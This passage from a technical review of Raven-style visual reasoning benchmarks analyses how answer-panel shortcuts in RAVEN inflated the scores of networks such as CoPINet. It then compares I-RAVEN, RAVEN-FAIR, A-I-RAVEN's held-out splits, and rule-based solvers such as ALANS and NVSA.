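| 2 | Pentagon | 0.9 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | Pentagon | 0.7 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | Pentagon | 0.7 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | Square | 0.9 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | Square | 0.9 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | Square | 0.7 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | Square | 0.7 | 3 | 3 |

Every value appears four times, so counting no longer helps. The panels are related like the corners of a cube. Each differs from three others in one attribute, from another three in two attributes, and from the last in all three. The generator could have produced the same set from any of the eight, so their similarities do not reveal which one it started from.

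The repair also makes the puzzles easier for a solver who uses the grid but misses some of the rules. The table below compares the two example sets.

| Rules found | Panels left, RAVEN example | Panels left, I-RAVEN example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| One | 5 or 6 | 4 |
| Two | 3 or 4 | 2 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |

A solver who finds two of the rules and then guesses is right 25% to 33% of the time on RAVEN and 50% of the time on I-RAVEN. Puzzles with two components have eight rules, but their I-RAVEN answers differ in only three attributes, so a solver can ignore the other rules. A network that reasons from the grid should therefore do at least as well on I-RAVEN as on RAVEN. If it does much worse, it was probably relying on the answer panels.

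Yang and Kunda argue that a reasonable context-blind score is slightly above chance, because wrong answers need to resemble the right one to be tempting. But an above-chance score may not be inevitable, since I-RAVEN's wrong answers resemble the right one without revealing it. However, only three of them are as close to the right answer as possible, compared with all seven in RAVEN.

### Scores without the question

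Małkiński and Mańdziuk collected the scores of networks that received only the answer panels:

| Context-blind network | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 71.9% | 12.2% |
| CoPINet | 94.2% | 14.2% |

Both networks scored far above the 12.5% expected from guessing on RAVEN, so the answer panels alone were usually enough to identify the correct answer. Their scores on I-RAVEN were close to chance.

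CoPINet's 14.2% may still reflect a small leak. With 14,000 test puzzles, the sampling error is about 0.3 points, so a score 1.7 points above chance is unlikely to be luck. Some values may be more common in right answers than in wrong ones. For example, a one-step progression through six sizes must end on one of the four largest if it rises and one of the four smallest if it falls. The middle two sizes are in both groups, so progressions end on them most often. If the replacement sizes are spread more evenly, a blind network could gain slightly by choosing medium-sized shapes more often.

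On the original RAVEN, networks that relied on the answer panels scored higher without the question, which was mostly a distraction to them. ResNet-18 scored 53.4% with all 16 panels, while the context-blind ResNet scored 71.9%. Differences in training may explain part of this gap, since another team's ResNet-18 reached 77.2% with the full puzzle. *The Scattering Compositional Learner* (Wu, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) reports that CoPINet's accuracy also rose, from 91.4% to 95.0%, when the context panels were blanked out.

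### CoPINet and the claim to surpass people

All five of RAVEN's designers also helped design CoPINet. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) reported in *Learning Perceptual Inference by Contrasting* that CoPINet scored 91.4% on RAVEN, compared with 84.4% for human participants. They wrote that it had surpassed human performance, but called the competition "inherently unfair" because the participants had no comparable training.

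The flaw undermines the claim more than the difference in training does. On I-RAVEN, CoPINet scored 46.1%, about 38 points below the human figure. Wu and colleagues trained it themselves and got 46.3%. The human participants took the original RAVEN, but I-RAVEN should be no harder for someone who solves the puzzles from the grid.

CoPINet's design made the shortcut easy to learn. It has a "contrast module", which its designers based on psychological research showing that people learn concepts well by comparing cases. For each answer *a*, the module calculates

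contrast(*a*) = *F*(*a*) − *h*(Σ *F*(*b*)), summing over all eight answers *b*

Here *F*(*a*) is the network's description of the grid completed with answer *a*, and *h* is a learned function that summarises what the eight completed grids have in common. The subtraction leaves what is distinctive about each answer. In the first example above, answer 2 would stand out for its square shape and answer 4 for its dark shade, while answer 5 would have little left over. The network then only has to choose the least distinctive answer.

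The subtraction can also remove information about the context panels that make up the question, because all eight completed grids share them. If *F* only added up the descriptions of the panels and *h* took the average, the context would cancel out entirely. CoPINet's actual calculations are more complicated, so it can still use some information from the context.

The flaw suggests a different interpretation of several results in the 2019 paper. In a simplified version of CoPINet, removing the contrast module cut accuracy on RAVEN from 86.2% to 20.8%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicitly contrasting cases is arguably crucial to reasoning in machines as well as in people. On PGM, however, removing the module lowered accuracy only from 51.0% to 42.1%. The module probably mattered so much more on RAVEN because it let the network use the shortcut.

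CoPINet's scores on individual layouts fit this explanation. It scored 99.7% on Up-Down and 95.1% on Center, although Up-Down puzzles have twice as many rules. People found Up-Down harder, scoring 81.8% on it and 95.5% on Center. Extra rules need not make puzzles harder for a network that solves them by comparing the answers. On I-RAVEN, CoPINet no longer did better on Up-Down, scoring 52.5% there and 54.4% on Center.

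The designers also trained CoPINet on smaller parts of the dataset, as a step towards a model that learns as efficiently as people do. After training on 658 RAVEN puzzles, it scored 44.5%, nearly as high as its later score on I-RAVEN with a training set about 64 times as large. With 21,000 puzzles, half of RAVEN's training set, it scored 86.4%, and the designers found it surprising that this matched human performance. These results mostly show how quickly a network can learn the shortcut.

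CoPINet's 46.1% on I-RAVEN is still well above chance, so it learned something from the grids. A solver that always found two of the three relevant rules and guessed between the two remaining panels would score 50%. CoPINet may be doing something similar, but it could also reach its average by solving some puzzles completely and guessing on others.

### SCL and other networks that did better after the repair

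SCL scored 91.6% on RAVEN and 95.0% on I-RAVEN. The next table compares it with other networks tested on both datasets. LEN is a relation network that compares panels in threes instead of pairs, and NCD is a later version of Zhuo and Kankanhalli's method of training without the correct answers. The figures come from Małkiński and Mańdziuk.

| Network | RAVEN | I-RAVEN | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
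| WReN | 14.7 | 23.8 | +9.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 53.4 | 40.3 | −13.1 |
| ResNet-18 with DRT | 59.6 | 40.4 | −19.2 |
| LEN | 72.9 | 41.4 | −31.5 |
| CoPINet | 91.4 | 46.1 | −45.3 |
| NCD | 37.0 | 48.2 | +11.2 |
| SCL | 91.6 | 95.0 | +3.4 |

Wu and colleagues confirmed that SCL was not using the shortcut. When they blanked out RAVEN's context panels, it scored 12.2%, which is chance. (Małkiński and Mańdziuk list 94.2% for this test, probably a copying error, since it is also the context-blind CoPINet's score.)

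SCL probably scores at chance without the context grid because, like WReN, it scores each answer separately, so its scores cannot reflect which values are common among the eight. Its accuracy on RAVEN must therefore come from the grid. But the chance score is not evidence that SCL learned to reason instead of using the shortcut, because it never had the information that the shortcut requires.

The flaw therefore doesn't undermine SCL's claim to exceed the human score, though the objection about unequal training still applies. On the original RAVEN, which the human participants also took, SCL scored higher than they did on six of the seven layouts and slightly lower on Out-InGrid (80.1% compared with 81.8%).

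After training SCL on I-RAVEN, Wu and colleagues could read the type, size and colour of objects from its internal representations with 99.4% accuracy on Center and 79.8% on 3x3Grid. This does not rule out a shortcut, because a network that looks for common values also needs to recognise them. The part of SCL that compares panels provides stronger evidence against a shortcut. In four of the seven layouts, its outputs formed well-separated clusters for the different rules, and telling rules apart requires the grid.

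Without the shortcut, accuracy depends heavily on the details of a network's design. When Wu and colleagues stopped SCL from applying the same small network to every group of numbers in a panel's description, its accuracy on I-RAVEN fell from 95.0% to 12.3%. SCL's success is not due to its size, since it has about 137,000 adjustable numbers and CoPINet has 1.7 million. SCL does need varied training. When they trained it on one layout at a time, its average accuracy fell to 85.4%, and it scored only 64.2% on each of 3x3Grid and Out-InGrid.

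WReN's results suggest that the flaw could also lower a network's score. On the original RAVEN, WReN scored 7.5% on Left-Right and 6.3% on Up-Down, well below chance. If a network like this fails to learn the rules and just tends to prefer darker shapes, it would choose answer 4, the darkest, in the star-shaped example. The wrong answers vary around the right one, so the right answer is seldom the most extreme in any respect, and a fixed preference like this does worse than guessing. On I-RAVEN, WReN scored over 21% on both layouts.

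NCD trains without being told which answers are right, so it gets no feedback that would teach it the shortcut. Its score was 11 points higher on I-RAVEN than on RAVEN, as expected if the new answer panels make the puzzles easier for a solver that finds only some of the rules.

Several other networks beat the human score on RAVEN, but Małkiński and Mańdziuk list no I-RAVEN scores for them. The networks' designs give some indication of which results to trust. DCNet (93.6%) contains a contrast module like CoPINet's, so it could have used the shortcut. Rel-Base (91.7%) processes one completed nine-panel grid at a time, as SCL does, so its score is more credible.

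### RAVEN-FAIR

RAVEN-FAIR uses a less regular method. The generator starts with only the right answer. It picks a panel at random from the answers it has so far, copies it and changes one attribute at random, then repeats this until it has eight answers. Later panels may therefore be copies of copies. For example, the generator might copy the pentagon of shade 6 and change the shape to a square, then copy that square and change its shade to 3.

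If a line joins each new panel to the one it came from, the result is a tree. The right answer usually has more lines than the others, because it is available for copying from the start. The generator copies it with certainty the first time, with probability 1/2 the second time, when there are two panels to choose from, and so on down to 1/7. Its expected number of lines is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 ≈ 2.6

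The tree has seven lines with two ends each, so the eight panels have an average of 14 / 8 = 1.75 lines each. The last panel always has exactly one.

A blind solver can exploit this difference by looking for panels that differ in a single attribute. If it could identify all seven lines, picked one at random and then chose one of its two ends at random, it would be right 2.6 / 14 ≈ 18.5% of the time. A better strategy could be more accurate, but no strategy that uses only the tree can exceed 50%. The first copy also has about 2.6 lines on average, and once it is made, the generator treats it exactly like the original, so a solver cannot tell the two apart from the tree alone.

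Małkiński and Mańdziuk report that a context-blind ResNet scored 17.2% on RAVEN-FAIR and 12.5% on I-RAVEN. RAVEN-FAIR's leak is small compared with the original RAVEN's, but a different network might score higher. On RAVEN, the context-blind CoPINet scored 22 points higher than the context-blind ResNet.

Yang and Kunda consider individual RAVEN-FAIR puzzles sound, but not the dataset as a whole. Someone who gets one puzzle without the grid has little reason to think that the panel with the most neighbours is correct, but a solver that works through many puzzles can discover that it often is. This matters for networks because they always train on many puzzles. A person who guessed how the answers were made could also use the pattern on a single puzzle.

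The leak is too small to explain high scores on RAVEN-FAIR. MRNet, for example, scored 84.0% on RAVEN and 86.8% on RAVEN-FAIR, so it must have relied mainly on the grid. Małkiński and Mańdziuk list the 86.8% in the same column as other networks' I-RAVEN scores, but they are not directly comparable. Małkiński and Mańdziuk recommend I-RAVEN for testing models, and Li chose it over RAVEN in 2025 because of the flaw in RAVEN's answer choices.

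## Withholding rules and attributes in the RAVEN family

I-RAVEN changes the answer choices so that a network has to use the grid, but it leaves the grids unchanged. Every pairing of rule and attribute in the test also appears in training, so a network that learns progression separately for each attribute can score as well as one that learns it as a general rule. Distinguishing them requires a held-out split, as in PGM.

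### A-I-RAVEN's ten splits

Małkiński and Mańdziuk built ten such splits and called the collection Attributeless-I-RAVEN, or A-I-RAVEN. In each split, the held-out attribute follows the same rule in every training and validation puzzle. In the test puzzles, it follows any of RAVEN's three other rules. The other attributes may follow any rule throughout.

| Held-out attribute | Splits | Rule in training | Rules in the test |
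|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, size, type or position | 4 | Constant | Progression, arithmetic, distribute three |
| Colour and size, colour and type, or size and type | 3 | Constant for both | Progression, arithmetic, distribute three |
| Colour | 3 | Progression, arithmetic or distribute three | The other three, including constant |

The position split also covers number.

Suppose the held-out attribute is type, meaning an object's shape. In training, one row might contain three squares that grow from panel to panel, and the next row three circles. In the test, a row might contain a square, a pentagon and a circle. The network was trained on the distribute-three rule, but only for other attributes such as size and colour.

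During training on PGM's held-out shape-colour split, a network can ignore the colour of shapes altogether. In A-I-RAVEN, an answer panel of the wrong colour breaks the constant rule, so the network must learn to perceive and compare colours. Poor perception alone is therefore a less convincing explanation for failure. However, colour stays constant along every row in all 42,000 training puzzles, so the network could learn that it never changes.

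### Scores with one or two attributes held out

Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained 13 models three times each, with auxiliary training. The table gives average test scores.

| Model | I-RAVEN | Colour | Position | Size | Type | Colour and size | Colour and type | Size and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRNet | 90.9 | 70.0 | 77.5 | 54.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 | 29.5 | 31.6 |
| RelBase | 89.6 | 67.4 | 76.6 | 51.1 | 44.1 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 31.1 |
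| PredRNet | 88.8 | 59.4 | 73.7 | 47.5 | 40.2 | 31.0 | 28.0 | 27.9 |
| MRNet | 86.7 | 33.6 | 62.6 | 20.6 | 19.4 | 18.7 | 20.0 | 28.2 |
| SCL | 83.4 | 65.1 | 76.7 | 65.6 | 49.5 | 40.8 | 32.0 | 33.5 |
| CPCNet | 70.4 | 51.2 | 68.3 | 43.5 | 38.6 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 24.1 |
| STSN | 59.0 | 39.3 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 39.1 | 27.3 | 21.9 | 12.3 |
| SRAN | 58.2 | 38.3 | 56.9 | 34.4 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 20.9 | 23.3 |
| CoPINet | 43.2 | 32.5 | 41.3 | 21.8 | 19.8 | 18.3 | 17.2 | 19.7 |
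| CNN-LSTM | 27.5 | 17.0 | 24.0 | 13.6 | 14.5 | 13.4 | 14.7 | 13.0 |
| ALANS | 27.0 | 15.2 | 16.0 | 23.3 | 19.0 | 15.1 | 17.7 | 15.7 |
| PrAE | 19.5 | 47.9 | 68.2 | 41.3 | 37.0 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 25.6 |
| WReN | 18.4 | 16.9 | 17.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 | 13.5 | 13.8 | 14.1 |

When the type attribute was held out, DRNet scored 44.3%, less than half its score on I-RAVEN, and SCL fell from 83.4% to 49.5%. Both did well on the training rules, with validation scores of 93.9% and 95.9% on that split. When two attributes were held out, no model scored above 41% on the test, although the best validation scores were 96% or higher.

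Network size made little difference. SCL, with about 0.6 million parameters, had the best average over the ten splits (56.3%), just ahead of DRNet (54.8%), which has 24.7 million.

The table is less reliable as a ranking. Małkiński and Mańdziuk used the same training settings for every model, without tuning each one or adding altered copies of the puzzles. Several models scored far below their designers' own results on I-RAVEN. CPCNet reached 70.4%, compared with the 98.5% its designers reported, and STSN, which divides panels into objects, reached 59.0%, compared with 95.7%. PrAE, the system with RAVEN's rules built in, scored 19.5%, compared with 77.0%, and oddly did better on every held-out split than on I-RAVEN itself. Training evidently failed in some of these cases, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the design generalises badly.

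The position scores are inflated because position and number cannot change in the four layouts without a grid, so the split withholds nothing there. DRNet scored between 97% and 99% on those four but averaged 49.5% on the three layouts with grids.

### What a solver can score without the held-out attribute

Chance, at 12.5%, is the wrong baseline for the 44% score, because a model can eliminate many answer panels using what it learned in training. The same was true for PGM's held-out pairs.

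None of the papers on these splits calculates what such a solver would score, but the score can be worked out from I-RAVEN's answer panels. In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2020) designed these panels to differ in only three attributes. In the Center layout, the three must be type, size and colour, because no other attribute that follows a rule can vary. A solver that has mastered size and colour but learned nothing about type can narrow the choice to two panels, so it scores 50% by guessing. If it has also learned nothing about colour, four panels remain and it scores 25%.

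The next table compares this baseline with Małkiński and Mańdziuk's results for the Center layout. All five networks scored over 98% on Center puzzles in ordinary I-RAVEN, where the rules were familiar.

| Center layout only | Colour | Size | Type | Colour and size | Colour and type | Size and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-knowledge baseline | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| SCL | 71.3 | 66.2 | 47.5 | 40.8 | 25.9 | 41.3 |
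| DRNet | 66.9 | 63.0 | 38.7 | 38.3 | 22.7 | 35.6 |
| RelBase | 62.8 | 59.3 | 39.4 | 36.5 | 23.2 | 33.3 |
| PredRNet | 52.9 | 55.4 | 30.3 | 31.2 | 20.6 | 25.8 |
| MRNet | 27.1 | 20.8 | 2.7 | 17.6 | 15.5 | 31.7 |

The best networks transferred some of what they had learned to colour and size. SCL scored 71.3% on colour, which is what a solver would score if it worked out the colour in about 43% of the puzzles and guessed between two panels in the rest. For type, there is no sign of transfer. The highest score among the 13 models was STSN's 48.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two panels.

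Scores below the baseline suggest that the networks learned a misleading tendency from the training puzzles. A network trained only on rows with a constant type may tend to choose an answer whose type already appears in the row. Under a progression or a distribute-three rule, the right answer has a type that is not yet in the row. The answer panels also include one wrong type, drawn from the other four, and two of those four are already in the row. If the generator picks evenly among the four, a network with this tendency would answer wrongly in half of the puzzles and guess between the two types in the other half, scoring 25%. The same tendency would give 30% for size, which has six values, and about 39% for colour, which has ten.

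Type may be the hardest attribute because there are so few types that a wrong answer is more likely to look like a continuation of the row. Małkiński and Mańdziuk suggest that networks have difficulty applying rules to new shape types, but all the shapes can appear in training. MRNet's 2.7% is too low to be explained by the small number of types alone. It had learned something that made it avoid the right answer almost every time, despite a validation score of 93.0% across all layouts.

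The 50% and 25% figures apply only to Center. A Left-Right puzzle has six attributes that can vary, three on each side, and the answers differ in only three of them. If the generator chooses evenly, colour makes no difference to the answers in 20% of the puzzles, matters on one side in 60%, and matters on both sides in 20%. A solver that knows nothing about colour then scores

0.2 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% + 0.2 × 25% = 55%

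In 2x2Grid and 3x3Grid, number or position can also differ, which raises the baseline to 62.5%. Averaged over all seven layouts, the baseline would be roughly 57% when one attribute (type, size or colour) is held out and 31% when two are. Four models (DRNet, RelBase, SCL and PredRNet) beat the average baseline for colour, only SCL beats it for size, and none beats it for type. Average scores are harder to interpret than the Center scores because networks make mistakes on crowded panels even when nothing is held out. In that setting, DRNet solved only 70.3% of the Out-InGrid puzzles in I-RAVEN.

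### Changing the rule that colour follows in training

Three of the splits replace the constant rule for colour with another one.

| Rule for colour in training | DRNet | RelBase | SCL | PrAE | PrAE's drop from validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70.0 | 67.4 | 65.1 | 47.9 | 13.0 |
| Progression | 72.8 | 73.0 | 75.6 | 62.3 | 2.8 |
| Arithmetic | 66.7 | 66.2 | 60.0 | 43.0 | 0.4 |
| Distribute three | 63.2 | 65.7 | 63.9 | 55.1 | 8.3 |

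Training on progressions gave slightly better results than training on constants. Part of the gain may come from the test, because a network trained on progressions is tested on the constant rule, which is probably easier than the progressions in the original colour split. SCL's 75.6% also had a standard deviation of ten points between runs.

PrAE's rules are built in, so withholding one from training does not remove it, and any drop in accuracy must come from the neural network that recognises the objects. Constant and distribute-three rules still hold if someone shuffles the labels of all ten shades, so the network cannot learn from them which shades are darker. Progression and arithmetic both depend on the order of the shades, and PrAE lost very little accuracy after training on either, though the arithmetic result is shaky because its test scores had a standard deviation of 26.5 points.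 This suggests another reason why networks trained on constants fail. They may have learned whether two shades match without learning how the shades are ordered.

### I-RAVEN-Mesh

In the same paper, Małkiński and Mańdziuk introduced I-RAVEN-Mesh, which adds a mesh of up to 12 lines to each I-RAVEN panel. One rule governs either the number of lines or their position. For example, the panels in a row may contain two, four and six lines. At least one wrong answer differs from the right one only in its mesh, so a solver cannot ignore the lines.

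The dataset measures how well a network can reuse what it has learned, because the network may train on mesh puzzles before the test. The researchers trained some networks on I-RAVEN first and others from scratch, then trained both groups on the same number of mesh puzzles. With 1/64 of the mesh training set, or about 656 puzzles, pretraining on I-RAVEN raised DRNet's score by 50.6 points and SCL's by 34.8, but raised the scores of RelBase, MRNet, CPCNet, SRAN and CoPINet by less than 15 points each. RelBase and DRNet had scored within 1.5 points of each other on I-RAVEN, so their scores there did not predict this difference. With the full mesh training set, pretraining still raised DRNet's score by 9.0 points.

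### Omitting a rule altogether

A-I-RAVEN's training sets include every rule on at least one attribute. In October 2025, Li tested what happens when training omits a rule entirely. One training set excluded every I-RAVEN puzzle with a progression on any attribute, and another excluded every puzzle with a progression or an arithmetic rule.

Li's main model was a transformer trained from scratch on descriptions of the panels instead of images. Each description gives every object's position and codes for its type, size, colour and angle. The transformer generates a description of the missing panel, and its answer counts as correct if that description leads to the right choice. Li also trained two image-based networks, CoPINet and DCNet.

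| Model | Progression omitted: familiar rules | Progression omitted: omitted rule | Both omitted: familiar rules | Both omitted: omitted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 92.6 | 47.0 | 93.4 | 31.5 |
| CoPINet | 58.5 | 30.3 | 72.8 | 16.1 |
| DCNet | 56.9 | 36.4 | 77.4 | 23.9 |

The transformer received the exact value of every attribute, so perception cannot explain its drops in accuracy. It solved every familiar puzzle in the Center layout but only 45.3% of the puzzles with a progression. Even on the latter, 96.9% of the symbols it wrote were correct. Li points out that answer panels often differ in only one or two symbols, so a single error can make it choose the wrong one.

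Li concludes that the models rely more on memorised patterns than on genuine reasoning. Whether the transformer's 47.0% supports this depends on what the test puzzles contain. Li describes them as containing only the omitted rule. If every attribute in them follows a progression, a solver that knows nothing about progressions would score 12.5%, and the transformer did surprisingly well by comparison. If the test contains ordinary puzzles with at least one progression each, many of their attributes follow familiar rules, and the same solver could score much higher.

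The table gives the partial-knowledge baseline for the second reading for Center, assuming that each available rule is equally common and that arithmetic never applies to type.

| Attributes with an omitted rule | Score after guessing | Share of puzzles, progression omitted | Share of puzzles, both omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Two | 25% | 27% | 40% |
| Three | 12.5% | 3% | 10% |
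| **Expected score** | | **42%** | **36%** |

The transformer scored 45.3% on Center with progression omitted and 33.9% with both rules omitted, close to the scores of a solver that handles the familiar attributes perfectly and guesses on the rest. This suggests that the transformer learned almost nothing about the omitted rules but still handled the familiar attributes when those rules appeared. If so, some of its fall from 47.0% to 31.5% occurred because omitting two rules leaves more attributes to guess in each puzzle.

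When Li removed a second rule from the training set, the image-based networks improved on the rules that remained, with DCNet rising from 56.9% to 77.4%. Li attributes this to the simpler mixture of rules. DCNet's score on the omitted rules fell.

### ALANS and its three splits

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2021) took the opposite approach in *Learning Algebraic Representation for Systematic Generalization in Abstract Reasoning*. They designed a system, ALANS, that works out the rule afresh for each puzzle and so should not need to have met it in training. They also created three splits to test it, all in the 3x3Grid layout:

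- **Systematicity.** Each kind of rule has several variants, and the test uses variants that are missing from training. For example, training might include progressions that rise by one and the test progressions that rise by two.
- **Productivity.** The network trains on constants and progressions and is tested on arithmetic. The designers regard arithmetic as a repeated progression, since adding three amounts to taking a step of one three times.
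- **Localism.** This is the reverse, with arithmetic in training and constants and progressions in the test.

ALANS uses a neural network to estimate the attributes in each panel. It then represents value *k* of an attribute as a matrix *V*(*k*) = *M*ᵏ*M*₀, where training determines *M* and *M*₀. Each step up the scale multiplies by *M* once more, so the representation has the order of the values built in. For a rule in which two panels determine the third, ALANS looks for the matrix *T* that best fits the top two rows. It minimises

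Σ ‖*V*(*x*) *T* *V*(*y*) − *V*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*T*‖²

where *x*, *y* and *z* are the values in a row and the second term keeps *T* small. It applies *T* to the first two panels of the bottom row and chooses the answer panel closest to the result.

A toy version with single numbers instead of matrices shows how the method can solve an addition puzzle without earlier practice with addition. It sets *M* = 2 and *M*₀ = 1 and ignores the second term. In the Center puzzle used earlier, the shades in the top row are 2, 3 and 5, which become 4, 8 and 32. Since 4 × *T* × 8 = 32, *T* must be 1. The middle row, with shades 1, 6 and 7, gives the same result, because 2 × 1 × 64 = 128. In the bottom row, shades 4 and 2 become 16 and 4, and 16 × 1 × 4 = 64 = 2⁶, so the missing shade is 6.

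Each split has 10,000 puzzles, 6,000 of them for training. The table gives scores with I-RAVEN's answer panels.

| Model | Systematicity | Productivity | Localism |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALANS | 64.8 | 65.6 | 65.9 |
| ALANS with perfect perception | 84.9 | 86.6 | 91.0 |
| ALANS with unrelated codes for values | 52.8 | 32.1 | 50.7 |
| SCL | 24.9 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| CoPINet | 18.4 | 29.1 | 31.9 |
| WReN | 15.0 | 18.0 | 19.7 |

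Replacing the ordered matrices with a separate code for each value halved ALANS's score on productivity, so much of that score depends on the ordering. Most of the remaining errors come from perception. ALANS identified only about 65% of colours correctly, and supplying the true attributes raised its average score from 65.4% to 87.5%.

CoPINet averaged 59.8% on these splits with RAVEN's original answer panels, but 26.4% with the panels used here, because the original panels contain a shortcut that works whatever rules the grid follows.

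Zhang and colleagues call the ordinary networks' fall in accuracy "devastating" and conclude that these networks cannot perform the abstraction the task requires. The evidence is weak for most of the networks, because they did poorly on the 3x3Grid layout even when no rules were withheld. In Hu and colleagues' tests, where networks trained on all the rules and on seven times as many puzzles across all layouts, CoPINet scored only 31.9% on 3x3Grid and WReN 23.5%. The evidence is much stronger for SCL, which averaged 25.7% on the three splits but had scored 64.2% on 3x3Grid in Wu and colleagues' tests, where nothing was held out.

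ALANS's advantage also comes partly from knowledge its designers supplied. ALANS contains the equation for rules with two inputs from the start, even when the training set has no such rule. During training, it also receives labels for the kind of rule on each attribute. It finds the particular rule in each puzzle, but that rule must take one of a few forms that people chose with RAVEN in mind.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk's results do not show whether the approach would also help with held-out attributes. In their tests, ALANS scored 27.0% on ordinary I-RAVEN, so it had barely learned the task even with nothing withheld. In the notes to their code, Zhang and colleagues warn that training ALANS from scratch is "extremely hard" and supply partly trained versions as a starting point. Their code also supports training only on single-component layouts, but four of A-I-RAVEN's seven layouts have two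 components.

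## Built-in rules, heavy training and the comparison with people

ALANS works out a rule for each puzzle, but only within a few forms that its designers supplied. Some solvers start with a complete list of the generator's rules. Most others start without rules but train on tens of thousands of puzzles, or over a million. People who take Raven's test get no list and very little practice, so a solver may match their score without having the same ability.

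### A solver that starts with the rules

The neuro-vector-symbolic architecture (NVSA), from IBM Research and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, has RAVEN's four rules built in. As *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* explains, it solves a puzzle in four steps:

1. Estimate the attributes of each panel as probabilities.
2. Test every known rule on the top two rows.
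3. Apply the likeliest rule to the bottom row.
4. Choose the answer panel closest to the result.

Only the first step involves a trained neural network. NVSA gives every type, size, colour and position a random vector of 512 numbers, each +1 or −1. It multiplies four of these vectors, one for each attribute, number by number to get a vector for one object, such as a small black pentagon in the centre. RAVEN allows 5 × 6 × 10 × 22 = 6,600 possible objects. A panel's vector is the sum of the vectors for its objects, and the network learns to produce this vector from an image of the panel. NVSA then compares the network's output with all 6,600 object vectors and converts the similarities into probabilities, such as 90% for colour 4 and 10% for colour 5.

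To test rules, NVSA codes a value *v* as *e*ᵛ, where *e* is another random vector and the power means combining *e* with itself *v* times. Combining two codes adds their values. In the Center puzzle used earlier, the shades are 2, 3 and 5 in the top row and 1, 6 and 7 in the middle row. NVSA's score for the addition rule is essentially

sim(*e*² ⊙ *e*³, *e*⁵) × sim(*e*¹ ⊙ *e*⁶, *e*⁷)

where ⊙ combines codes and sim measures similarity. Both similarities are as high as possible here, because 2 + 3 = 5 and 1 + 6 = 7. Each of the other rules has its own formula.

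The bottom row begins with shades 4 and 2, so the addition rule predicts *e*⁴ ⊙ *e*² = *e*⁶, or shade 6. If the network gave the first shade a 10% chance of being 5, the prediction would be 90% shade 6 and 10% shade 7. NVSA makes such a prediction for every attribute and picks the answer panel whose probabilities are closest to these predictions.

NVSA scored 87.7% on RAVEN and 88.1% on I-RAVEN. It makes its prediction first and then compares each answer panel with that prediction separately, so it could not use the shortcut in RAVEN's answer panels. On PGM it scored 68.3%, well below the best networks without built-in rules, although the test conditions may have differed.

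Most of NVSA's errors on I-RAVEN came from perception. When the researchers trained its network on the true attributes of every object, its score rose to 99.0%. Even without those labels, NVSA had a lot of help. The researchers trained it on the correct rule for each attribute as well as the correct answers, trained a separate copy for each layout, and started with a network already trained on ordinary photographs.

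Even when a system is given the rules, finding the right one can take a long time. In the 3x3Grid layout, objects can occupy the slots in 511 ways, so a distribute-three rule on position has over 260 million possible versions. PrAE, an earlier system with the same rules, took 10.7 days to solve 2,000 of these puzzles when it had to check every version. NVSA uses codes that let it test many versions at once, which reduced the time to about an hour.

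The researchers also withheld some pairings of rule and attribute from training, and NVSA did far better on them than CoPINet. But the withheld rule was still on NVSA's list of rules, so withholding it affected only the perceptual network. In its basic form, that network could not recognise objects that combined familiar attribute values in new ways, and a modified version reached at most 72%.

### Solvers that learn the rules

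Hersche, di Stefano and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures*, replaced NVSA's list of rules with a template. In terms of attribute values, the template is

missing value = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃) − (*c*₄ + *c*₅ + *c*₆)

Each *c* is either zero or the value in one of the eight context panels, and training determines which. If *x*₃₁ is the value in the third row and first column, the template can express RAVEN's rules as follows:

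| Rule | Missing value |
|---|---|
| Constant | *x*₃₂ |
| Arithmetic (addition) | *x*₃₁ + *x*₃₂ |
| Progression | *x*₃₂ + *x*₃₂ − *x*₃₁ |
| Distribute three | *x*₁₁ + *x*₁₂ + *x*₁₃ − *x*₃₁ − *x*₃₂ |

The system found its own formula for progressions, *x*₃₁ + *x*₁₃ − *x*₁₁, which adds the total rise in the top row to the first value in the bottom row. In the Center puzzle, if the six sizes are numbered from 1 to 6, the top row runs from 1 to 3 and the bottom row starts at 4, so the missing size is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6.

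With nine options for each of six places, the template allows 9⁶ = 531,441 formulas, though many are equivalent. The system therefore searches for rules, but only among sums and differences. It scored 84.1% on I-RAVEN, and 81.0% after a single pass through the training set. It received the true attribute values instead of images, so its scores are not directly comparable with NVSA's 88.1%. Its main weakness is position, whose rules operate on sets of slots and do not fit the template.

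Hersche and colleagues also withheld one pairing of rule and attribute at a time, using only the Center layout. Their system scored at least 98.8% on every withheld pairing, while a simple neural network scored between 14.8% and 75.0%. The designers built in the generalisation that a held-out split is supposed to test, because the system applies the same formulas to all attributes, so anything it learns about size also applies to colour.

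The reasoning part of a logic network published in November 2026 by Eren and colleagues learns only from the correct answers, and the network has no list of rules or template. A vision module, trained beforehand to reconstruct images, divides the grid into objects and describes each with 320 binary digits. For every pair of objects, small look-up tables compare the two descriptions digit by digit. Each table has one entry for each combination of two digits, so it can learn to detect a match or a difference. Further tables combine these results, and the number of 1s in the final output is the score for an answer panel.

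Eren and colleagues tested this network on simpler matrices, not on PGM or RAVEN. Each matrix had one object per panel and one to three rules, and there were 5,000 training puzzles for each number of rules.

| Rules per puzzle | Logic network, familiar shapes | Logic network, new shapes | Slot Abstractor, familiar shapes | Slot Abstractor, new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 94.4 | 83.8 | 99.5 | 92.3 |
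| Two | 84.7 | 75.9 | 92.1 | 80.0 |
| Three | 80.3 | 70.4 | 88.3 | 78.3 |

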